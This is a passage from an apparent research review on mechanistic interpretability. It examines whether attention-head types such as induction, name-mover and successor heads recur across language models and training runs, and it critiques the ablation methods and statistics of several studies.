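Bali and colleagues also measured how much each head resembles the other heads in its layer, using the same cosine similarity between attention patterns. The middle layers had the most distinctive heads and were also the least stable. This fits the idea that unique heads are harder to match, though the two measures are not fully independent. If most heads in a layer attend mainly to the first token, they will resemble both each other and the heads in other runs.

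The link between uniqueness and importance is less certain. If uniqueness fully explained why unstable heads matter more, they should also matter more in early layers, wherever some heads have copies and others don't. But the effect may be undetectable there. Layer 1 of the 8-layer model, for example, had an average stability of 1.0, so there was almost no variation in stability to correlate with importance.

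Late layers also pose a problem for the explanation, because their heads are more alike than those in the middle layers, yet unstable heads are supposed to matter most there. A layer's average similarity could hide one or two unique heads among several near-copies, and the explanation predicts a strong effect in such a layer. The researchers already have a similarity score for every head, so they could check whether it predicts the rise in perplexity better than stability does.

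Removing stable heads might also cause little damage because they do very little, not because other heads can replace them. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* found that more than 12% of heads were inactive on average. Removing them in specific contexts kept accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1% of the original model's. An attention sink that adds almost nothing to the residual stream would be easy to match in another run and harmless to remove, even if no other head could do its job. Ablating a whole group of similar heads would distinguish the two explanations, because the damage should be large if the heads back each other up and small if they are all inactive.

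### A physics model whose important heads seem to recur

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about importance and recurrence. They trained a small transformer from five different seeds to classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collider collisions, by whether they came from a top quark. The model has four main attention layers with four heads each, and all five versions performed almost equally well.

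They zero-ablated each of the 16 heads and measured the drop in logit difference, the model's preference for "top quark" over the alternative, averaged over 5,000 top-quark jets. Removing L0H1 (layer 0, head 1, counting from zero) and L1H3 caused the largest drops, 1.49 and 1.47. The reported standard deviation across seeds was only 0.050 to 0.056 for every head. The same six heads ranked highest in all five runs, though their order varied somewhat.

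When the researchers kept only these six heads in one of the models, its AUROC for telling top-quark jets from background jets was 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. Only 8 of 200 random sets of six heads did as well. So the ranking identifies useful heads in that model, although other combinations work too.

The cross-seed result is harder to interpret because the paper averages importance across runs for heads with the same number and gives no rule for matching heads between runs. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that the order of heads is as arbitrary as the order of neurons. To account for this arbitrary order, *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) matches heads by the correlations between their activations before combining two models.

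The jet model's heads can be reordered in fewer ways than those of most models. The model computes four sets of scores for each pair of particles, one for each head number, and uses the same four sets in every layer. Swapping two head numbers therefore means swapping them in all the layers at once, which leaves 24 possible orders. Only one of these keeps the same six labels at the top. If all five runs had learned an identical circuit but numbered its heads at random, the chance of the same six labels ranking highest in every run would be 1 in 24⁴, or about 1 in 330,000.

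Something other than independent training probably explains the agreement. The five runs may have started from the same weights and differed only in the order of the data, or the researchers may have aligned the heads without reporting it. The reported spread might also come from the sample of jets rather than the seeds. The logit difference averaged about 3.7 for top-quark jets, so a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4 across jets is plausible. That would give a sampling error of 0.050 to 0.056 over 5,000 jets. The 16 separate values for each seed would show which explanation is right.

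*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) compared the positions of selected heads across separate training runs of video models. In the smaller models, two runs had five positions in common, compared with 0.82 expected by chance. But nearly all the evidence came from the first layer, where heads were selected repeatedly in both runs. Within that layer, head numbers agreed no more than expected by chance, which is consistent with the numbering being arbitrary. With the first layer excluded, none of the nine comparisons between runs was significant.

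### Near-copies in the jet model

The jet model also provides some evidence against the uniqueness explanation. The two heads that are most damaging to remove both have average outputs similar to those of other heads in the same layer. L0H1 has a cosine of 0.92 with L0H2, and L1H3 has cosines of 0.95 with L1H0 and 0.90 with L1H1. If having a near-copy made a head easy to do without, these two should have been among the least damaging to remove.

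However, whether two heads count as copies depends on what the researcher compares. L0H1 tends to attend to pairs of particles with a low combined mass, and L0H2 to pairs with a high one. They would probably look very different in Bali and colleagues' comparison of attention patterns. L1H3 and L1H0 are a better counterexample because both favour high-mass pairs and have similar outputs.

Rai and Ganguly tested whether similar heads could replace each other by removing two at a time. These are the drops in logit difference for pairs in the same layer, with the single-head values worked out from the sums they report:

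| Pair | First head only | Second head only | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They interpret the small combined effects as redundancy. But if two heads back each other up, removing both should do more damage than removing either one. In all four pairs, removing both does exactly as much damage as removing the less important head alone, most likely because an error in the code left one head of each pair in place. If so, the experiment doesn't show whether these heads can replace each other.

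Neither study tested whether matching heads are equally important in different runs. Bali and colleagues matched heads across runs but ablated them in only one run, while Rai and Ganguly ablated heads in five runs but did not report matching them. A researcher could test this with the models Bali and colleagues published by finding each head's best match in another run, ablating each head in its own model, and comparing the increases in perplexity.

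## The same head types in three language models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, matched attention heads across three language models from different families and removed them in each. Heads count as the same type if they attend to the same kind of position, such as the previous token, which is a much looser rule than Bali and colleagues' comparison of whole attention patterns. Heads of every type turned up in all three models, but removing them had very different effects.

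### Indirect object identification

Most of the evidence comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including these types:

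- Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position after it. Other heads use this to detect that "John" has already appeared.
- S-Inhibition heads act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the second "John" and send a signal that makes the name-movers attend less to John.
- Name-mover heads also act at the end. They attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

### Choosing and removing the heads

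Xu looked for these head types in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 small subnetworks per layer. It uses eight of them for each token, so only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active per token.

A previous-token head had to give the previous token at least 100 times as much attention as it gave other positions on average. Eight or nine heads in each model qualified. For name-movers, Xu used a ratio measured at the end of the prompt:

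name-mover score = attention to "Mary" / the larger of the attention to the first and second "John"

The five heads with the highest scores became the name-mover group. A head that gives 40% of its attention to Mary and at most 10% to either John scores 4. A head that gives Mary 4% and either John at most 1%, and attends mostly to something else, also scores 4 because the rule sets no minimum. The rule would return five "name-movers" even from an untrained model, so this type recurs partly because of how the method selects heads.

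The rule for S-Inhibition heads was stricter. A head had to give one occurrence of "John" at least 10% of its attention and at least twice as much as it gave "Mary". Of the heads that qualified, Xu took the five that attended to "John" most.

These rules classify heads only by where they attend, not by what they write. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 Small that attend to names as name-movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Xu's rule doesn't distinguish these negative name-movers from ordinary ones, and removing a group that contained both could have almost any effect.

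Xu mean-ablated each group, using averages over the task's prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts can preserve that information and weaken the ablation. Wang and colleagues deliberately used averages over prompts with three different names. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), the companion paper that introduced the method, describes zero ablation instead.

### The results for IOI

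The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 500 prompts. A prompt counts as correct only if the right name is the model's top guess among all tokens. The brackets show the mean and standard deviation for ten matched random controls.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
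| Name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-Inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | about 0 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

The most damaging group is the previous-token heads in Pythia, the S-Inhibition heads in OLMo and the name-movers in OLMoE. A researcher who found the most important heads in one of these models and looked for the same type in another would therefore have picked the wrong group.

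With no heads removed, all three models ranked the right name above the subject's on at least 99.6% of prompts, so nearly all their errors were prompts where some other word, such as "the", came first. When removing the previous-token heads raised OLMoE's accuracy by 26 points, the right name must have moved ahead of those other words. The gain doesn't show that these heads had been making it harder for OLMoE to tell Mary from John.

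The largest effect in the table, Pythia's drop of 82 points, has no ten-draw control. The companion paper gives a control for previous-token heads on another task, but in all three models its values are identical to those for a different group of heads, so one set was probably copied from the other. Single draws are also risky in Pythia, because removing random heads on that other task gave scores from 0.65% to 36%, compared with the model's normal 4%.

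Still, removing the same previous-token heads left Pythia's accuracy unchanged on a task about years and lowered it by only 6 points on a task about where people live. General damage to the model would probably have affected those tasks too, so the large effect on IOI is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

### Removing two groups together

In Pythia, removing the name-movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, and removing the S-Inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33. If the effects added up, removing both groups would lower accuracy by 26 points. Xu found that it fell by 53, to 37.6%. The average logit difference between the right name and the subject's name fell from +4.00 to −0.47. Before the ablation, Pythia typically gave "Mary" about 55 times the probability of "John" (e⁴ ≈ 55). Afterwards, it typically gave "John" about 1.6 times the probability of "Mary".

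The effect of removing the name-movers therefore depends on which other heads remain. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small. Removing all the name-movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do little took over. By Xu's method, GPT-2 Small's name-movers might look unimportant even though they write the answer, and Pythia's may look unimportant for the same reason.

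Other evidence suggests that name-movers do contribute in Pythia. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found them among the main contributors to the IOI circuits of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They selected circuits by estimating the effect of corrupting each connection, and scored heads on whether they behaved like name-movers. Heads identified this way are more likely to be actual name-movers than heads chosen by an attention ratio alone.

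Xu interprets the joint ablation as evidence of two redundant routes to the answer, one through the early previous-token heads and one through the late heads. But if the routes were redundant, either one alone should preserve most of the accuracy. Pythia's accuracy fell to about 8% without the previous-token heads and to 37.6% without the two late groups, even though the other route was intact each time. A single chain, in which the late heads use the early heads' output, fits these results better. Xu reports no control that removes ten random heads, so some of the joint effect could come from the number of heads removed.

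### A smaller margin with the same accuracy

Removing the S-Inhibition heads from OLMoE lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, which means the right name went from about 52 times as probable as the subject's name to 2.6 times. Accuracy was almost unchanged because the right name was still the more probable of the two on nearly every prompt.

Whether these heads matter in OLMoE therefore depends on the measure, as it did for entropy neurons. They affect accuracy less than the average random group from the same layers does. They seem to have a large effect on the logit difference, though Xu doesn't report how much the random groups lowered it. The same pattern appeared in OLMo on the task about years, where removing the heads Xu selected reduced the margin by 1.98 but accuracy by only 0.6 points.

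### Five kinds of outcome

Xu sorts the results into five categories, based on the change after ablation and its ratio to the change in the random controls:

| Category | Criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect of any group for that model and task, and at least 3 times the control's | S-Inhibition heads in OLMo |
| Secondary cause | Usually at least 10 points and at least 3 times the control's effect, but another group has a larger one | S-Inhibition heads in Pythia |
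| Correlate | Little or no effect, although the heads attend where expected | Name-movers in Pythia |
| Interferer | Removing the group improves performance, and removing its heads one at a time confirms this | Heads selected for variable binding in Pythia |
| Null | Within about one standard deviation of the control, or at most twice its effect | S-Inhibition heads in OLMoE, by accuracy |

The interferer category is useful when ranking components by causal effect, because a ranking based only on the size of the effect would group heads that hinder a task with heads that perform it.

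The boundaries are less useful. Correlates and nulls are hard to tell apart, because both attend to the right place and have little effect. A group with a ratio between 2 and 3 fits no category. Xu doesn't always follow the thresholds. OLMo's name-movers should count as a null, because their effect was only 1.8 times the control's and within one standard deviation of it, but the paper lists them as a partial secondary cause.

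The ratio is also unstable when the control's effect is close to zero. OLMoE's name-movers had 34 times the effect of their control, compared with 7.4 times for Pythia's S-Inhibition heads. But OLMoE's control averaged −0.5 over ten draws, with a standard deviation of 5.1. By chance, the average could easily have been −2, which would have made the ratio 9. Measured in standard deviations from the control, the two results are about equally strong, at 3.4 for the name-movers and 3.9 for the S-Inhibition heads.

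### Three other tasks

Xu ran the same tests on three more tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In successor, it continues a sequence such as the days of the week. In variable binding, it is told where two people live and then completes a sentence about one of them. For each task, Xu selected the five heads that attended most selectively to a relevant position.

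| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| Successor | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |
| Variable binding | +37 (−8) | −27 (+6) | −9 (about −6) |

The variable-binding controls are single draws.

The successor results show that matched random controls can fail in early layers. All five of OLMo's selected heads were in its first layer, where removing any five heads is very damaging. Removing the selected heads did 23 points more damage than removing the average random group, a difference of only 1.3 standard deviations. In Pythia, removing random groups changed accuracy by between −73 and +1 points, so the −38 from removing the selected heads is well within the range of chance.

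For variable binding in Pythia, removing the selected heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. The logit difference between the right and wrong cities also rose by 1.04, so Pythia did get better at choosing between them. Four of the five heads mainly attend to the first token on general test sequences. When Xu excluded such heads and selected again, removing the new group lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same correction failed in OLMo, where the heads that helped with the task also mainly attend to the first token.

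One of the excluded heads was also Pythia's highest-scoring name-mover by attention ratio, with a score of 19.9, so its main function may not be name-moving.

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model have the same most important group with a similar effect. But on variable binding, the previous-token heads were the most important group in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE. Removing them also did the most damage in OLMoE on the other two new tasks. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models generally rely on previous-token heads for such computations, though the evidence is three tasks in one model.

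The study also can't show that architecture or training data caused the differences, because it includes only one training run of each model. In the companion paper, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model from six seeds to retrieve a codeword from earlier in the text. The selected heads were all in the first layer in one run and in the last three layers in the other five. Three runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model might therefore differ too. The results come from one author, and nobody has yet repeated them with other seeds.

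### Does GPT-2 Small fail the task?

Xu reports that GPT-2 Small can't do IOI. Its top prediction was right on 13% of prompts, and it ranked the right name above the subject's on only 57%, barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small ranked the right name higher on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts.

Prompt format doesn't explain the conflict. Xu's template is "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave a [object] to", which matches Wang and colleagues' example almost word for word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses nearly the same wording and reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 Small.

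Xu probably tested a different model from the GPT-2 Small that OpenAI released. The companion paper's "GPT-2 124M" has the same architecture, but it was trained with nanoGPT, an open-source training program, on FineWeb-10B, a web dataset of about 10 billion tokens. If Xu also used this model for IOI, the low scores are not evidence about OpenAI's model. The replica may also have trained too briefly to learn the task well. Tigges and colleagues found that name-movers appear in Pythia models after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Running Xu's 500 prompts on OpenAI's weights would show whether that model also scores low.

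The mix-up matters because Xu excluded GPT-2 Small as a test case because of these scores. Researchers know its IOI circuit better than any other model's, so it was the obvious model for checking whether the selection rules find real name-movers and S-Inhibition heads. Without that check, some of the disagreement between the three larger models could come from the rules selecting different kinds of head in each.

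### Numerical comparison within and across families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) found more agreement, but mainly among models from the same family. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", which all six answered correctly at least 98% of the time. They then patched each head's activation from a prompt where the answer is "Yes" into the same question with the numbers swapped, where the answer is "No". They measured how far this moved the output towards "Yes", on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is a complete switch.

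| Model | Highest-scoring head | Second-highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.2 |

They conclude that one or two heads perform the comparison in the Qwen models, while many heads share it in Llama and Gemma. The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, where the top head stands out from the second more than in any Qwen model.

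Their better evidence comes from plotting the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variation to see where the answer first appears. In the Qwen models, "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed together before the layer with the top head and separate after it, which suggests that layer computed the answer. In Llama and Gemma, the prompts were at least partly separate before the top head, by two layers in Llama and several in Gemma, so those heads are probably passing on an answer that earlier components computed. But the plots can miss a signal that lies along other directions, so the Qwen models might also compute the answer before the top head's layer. A classifier trained on the whole residual stream would be a stronger test.

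The agreement within the Qwen family is also only partial. In the two smallest models, one earlier head feeds both of the top heads, with effects of 0.10 to 0.25. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest connection the researchers list has an effect of only 0.019 and doesn't involve the top head. They didn't trace connections in Llama or Gemma. The Llama and Gemma models were also trained to follow instructions, so a difference in training could account for some of the contrast.

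*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) found a similar contrast between families on IOI. Removing a single head reduced the logit difference by at least 80% in three Qwen2.5 models, while the same reduction took removing two to five heads in three Pythia models. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, which makes several of Qwen's heads share keys and values. If removing a "head" meant zeroing those shared values, it would have disabled six or seven heads at once, making Qwen's circuits look more concentrated than they are. In two of the Qwen models the critical head was in the first layer, but the control removed a random head from the middle layers, so it doesn't show whether removing any other first-layer head would have done as much damage.

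## Induction heads: found in every model, needed to different degrees

The head types for indirect object identification come from a single task. Induction heads perform a more general kind of copying and are the standard example of a component that recurs across language models.

Suppose a model reads "Mrs Green opened the door. The visitor thanked Mrs", with each word as one token. An induction head at the second "Mrs" attends to "Green", the token that followed "Mrs" the first time, and raises its probability of coming next. This takes two heads in different layers:

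1. A previous-token head copies information about the first "Mrs" to the position of "Green".
2. The induction head, at the second "Mrs", searches for a position that follows an earlier "Mrs". It finds "Green" and copies it to the output.

Because the meaning of the words plays no part, researchers can find induction heads by repeating random tokens and checking where each head attends.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked induction heads to in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In small models, this gap grew when induction heads appeared during training, and shrank when the researchers removed them. But they found that the contributions of different heads don't simply add up. They suggested, for instance, that a later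 mechanism might use two heads and still work reasonably well with one.

### The five strongest heads and the heads around them

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed induction heads from six models. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Nothing but copying can predict the second block, so Wang measured the

induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

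In GPT-2 Small, the two losses were 12.61 and 0.21, a gain of 12.40. After Wang mean-ablated the five heads with the highest induction scores, the losses were 12.51 and 7.65, so the gain fell by 60.8%, to 4.86.

Wang also removed a wider group of heads, chosen from the model's weights. For each pair of heads in different layers, Wang calculated the overlap between the directions one head writes to and those the other reads from. A clustering algorithm then sorted the heads into communities based on the largest overlaps. The table shows the share of the induction gain lost after removing the five heads, the community that held most of them, or random heads.

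| Model | Community size | Five heads | Community without the five | Whole community | Random, same layers | Random, outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
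| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium give the cleanest comparison because removing random heads had almost no effect in either. The whole community of induction heads matters about equally in both, but the five strongest heads account for most of the gain in one model and very little of it in the other.

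GPT-2 Medium's five strongest heads matter more than the 4.7% figure suggests. Removing them raised the second-block loss from 0.20 to 0.62, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 82% to 54%. The increase in loss is small compared with the gain of 12.4, but the model copies noticeably worse. In GPT-2 Small, the same probability fell from 81% to 0.05%, so the model almost stopped copying.

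Model size doesn't fully explain the difference. The five heads are a smaller share of all heads in Pythia-2.8B than in GPT-2 Medium, yet removing them degrades Pythia's performance far more.

The other results for whole communities are weaker evidence. In GPT-2 Large, removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8, so it damaged much more than copying. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads also destroyed most of the gain, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of all heads, and half of the heads in the same-layer control come from the community itself. In the other, more informative control, removing 443 of the 581 heads outside the community reduced the gain by only 2.9%. Copying therefore does depend on the community, but that still leaves many heads to search through.

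Wang treats the rest of the community as redundant machinery that a search for individual induction heads would miss. A breakdown for GPT-2 Small partly supports this:

| Heads removed from GPT-2 Small | Number | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Main previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| The other 24 non-induction heads | 24 | 13.5% |
| Both of these groups | 25 | 72.9% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
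| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Removing the previous-token head together with the other 24 does almost five times as much damage as the two separate effects added together, as one would expect if some of the 24 can take over the previous-token head's job. By contrast, the separate effects of removing the five induction heads and the other 25 add up to 134%, more than the effect of removing the whole community. That fits a chain in which the 25 supply information that the five need, so removing either group stops the copying. The community therefore seems to contain the induction heads' inputs as well as backups.

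### Two to eleven heads in three larger models

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu counted how many heads perform induction in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each of 2,000 test sequences contained a random pair of tokens, A and B, and ended with a second A, so the correct next token was B. Xu scored each head by its attention to B, relative to attention spread evenly over the text, then zero-ablated every head that scored above a cutoff, repeating this for several cutoffs.

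| Model | Normal accuracy | Heads removed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 3 | 0.25% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 6 | 0.05% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 11 | 0% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 2 | 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 4 | 0% |

Xu concludes that OLMo relies on two sharply specialized heads, while Pythia distributes the task across six or more. But OLMo normally got only 20 of 2,000 answers right, and it still got one right without the two heads. All three models do badly, probably because a single repeated token is weak evidence that the text is about to repeat. When the right token is barely the top guess, a small disturbance can displace it. These head counts may therefore be too low for text with longer repeats, where the right token would lead by more.

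Removing the selected heads lowered accuracy more than removing matched random heads. Xu ran nine of these random controls for each model, sized for a wider selection of induction heads, and accuracy stayed higher in all of them. In OLMoE, removing the four induction heads also worsened predictions on ordinary web text at positions where the next token had appeared before.

One head in the smaller Pythia 410M shows a problem with sorting heads into types. It attends mainly to the first token, so a rule that gives each head a single type would classify it as an attention sink. But it also has a high induction score, and removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test.

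### Self-repair

Self-repair could explain some of these small effects. Researchers first saw it in the backup name-movers of GPT-2 Small. McGrath and colleagues (2023) then found it after removing whole layers from a model tested on factual statements. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed that it also happens on ordinary text after removing a single head.

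They compared two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the right token's logit. The total effect is the change in that logit when a researcher replaces the head's output and lets all the later layers respond. The difference between them measures the compensation:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The two quantities together distinguish most of the possible cases:

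| Kind of head | Direct effect | Change in logit when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Used, without compensation | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Used, with full compensation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Used only by later components | 0 | −0.5 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 0 |

Ablation alone can't distinguish an irrelevant head from one that directly affects the output but can be removed with little change in performance. Measuring the direct effect can. The direct effect alone would miss heads that act through other heads, including previous-token heads that only supply information to induction heads. Neither measurement distinguishes an irrelevant head from a backup head that stays inactive until another head is removed.

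Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it overcompensated, so removing an attention head improved the prediction.

Some of the compensation, possibly 30%, comes from the final layer normalization rather than other heads or neurons. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization scales up what is left, as it does when researchers remove an entropy neuron. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the scaling 2% stronger. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed what it does. How often the scaling gets stronger depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct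 effect was largest, zero ablation strengthened the scaling every time, while replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text did so 91% of the time.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a way to identify dormant backups. They remove a known set of main heads first and then measure how much more each remaining head matters:

backup score = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

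They tested this by removing GPT-2 Small's three main name-mover heads. The backup score identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed first. The method's main limitation is that it requires already knowing the main heads.

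Researchers can detect redundancy by removing heads as a group, without first identifying which heads are backups. In one of the small models that Xu trained to retrieve a codeword, removing each of four heads on its own lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points. Removing all four together lowered it by 69 points, almost twice the sum of the individual drops.

Ablating five induction heads in GPT-2 Medium may have had a small effect because dormant backup heads took over, or because the model already had more active induction heads than it needed. Measuring the remaining heads' direct effects on the copied token's logit before and after the ablation would help distinguish these explanations. Heads that were already active would raise that logit in the intact model, while dormant backups would raise it only after the ablation.

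### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a less famous type, function-vector heads. These are important for few-shot tasks, in which a prompt gives several examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small", and the model has to continue the pattern. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task. The researchers scored each head in three steps:

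1. Average the head's output over correct prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Patch the average output into the shuffled prompts, and measure how far it moves the model towards the right answer.

Of the 12 models studied, which had 70 million to 7 billion parameters, seven had no head in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But heads that scored highly on one measure usually scored well above average on the other, so removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information.

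Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy substantially. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two types mattered about equally.

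Self-repair is unlikely to explain this result, because Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of all heads at once, probably including many backup heads. But the comparison favours function-vector heads in another way, because their score already measures causal effect on few-shot tasks, while the induction score only measures where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

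The ranking also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the gap in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. Induction heads therefore still matter in larger models, but more for predicting long texts than for learning a task from examples.

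Induction heads recurred more consistently than function-vector heads but mattered less for few-shot accuracy. Induction scores were similar across the 12 models, while function-vector scores varied more and were low in Pythia-70M and Llama 2. Induction heads may also matter more during training than afterwards. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Preventing induction heads from forming would test this.

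In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by adding short sequences of repeated random tokens to the training data. They then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and measured the change in few-shot performance. Figures in brackets show the change after removing the same number of random heads.

| Model size | Natural text only | Natural text and repeated sequences |
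|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −4.9% (+7.3%) |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) |
| 1 billion | −19.5% (−4.0%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |

They conclude that the models trained only on natural text depend more on their induction heads. But subtracting the random control reverses this order at 0.5 billion parameters, where the drops become 10.4 points for the model trained on natural text and 14.1 for the one trained on the mixture. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text also had the stronger early induction heads, so its greater dependence on them is expected. The only remaining support comes from the smallest model, where removing random heads improved performance by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. The idea that a stronger induction score need not mean greater dependence is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

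### Successor heads

A head that recurs across models can also matter a great deal on a few inputs and hardly at all on the rest. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". The researchers found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though GPT-2 Large had none by their definition.

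Their matching rule tests what a head writes, which is closer to a test of function than the rules for induction heads, which test where a head attends. They pass a token such as "Monday" through the model's first MLP block and then through the head's weights. The head succeeds if it raises the score for "Tuesday" more than for any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence. The similarity across models may extend beyond these heads, since in three models, SAEs trained on the first MLP block's output found features shared by numbers with the same last digit.

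In Pythia-1.4B, one head scores eight times as high as any other. Gould and colleagues compared the direct effects of all the heads in 64 passages where the next token continued a numbered list. The successor head contributed most to the right answer in all 64.

On randomly chosen text, the same head had a wider range of uses. Continuing a sequence accounted for 38% of the loss reduction from its direct effect, and the rest included completing acronyms and copying earlier tokens. The 38% is a share of the head's own contribution, which may be a tiny part of the model's performance. If removing a head raised the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand and did nothing elsewhere, the average loss would rise by 0.002. Such a head would rank near the bottom on ordinary text but could rank first on numbered lists.

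Gould and colleagues say the experiment shows that successor heads are necessary for numbered lists. But a direct effect does not include any compensation by later components, so Pythia might still continue the list without this head. Measuring accuracy on the same 64 passages after a full ablation would test this.

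## Why the two tests come apart and what to check

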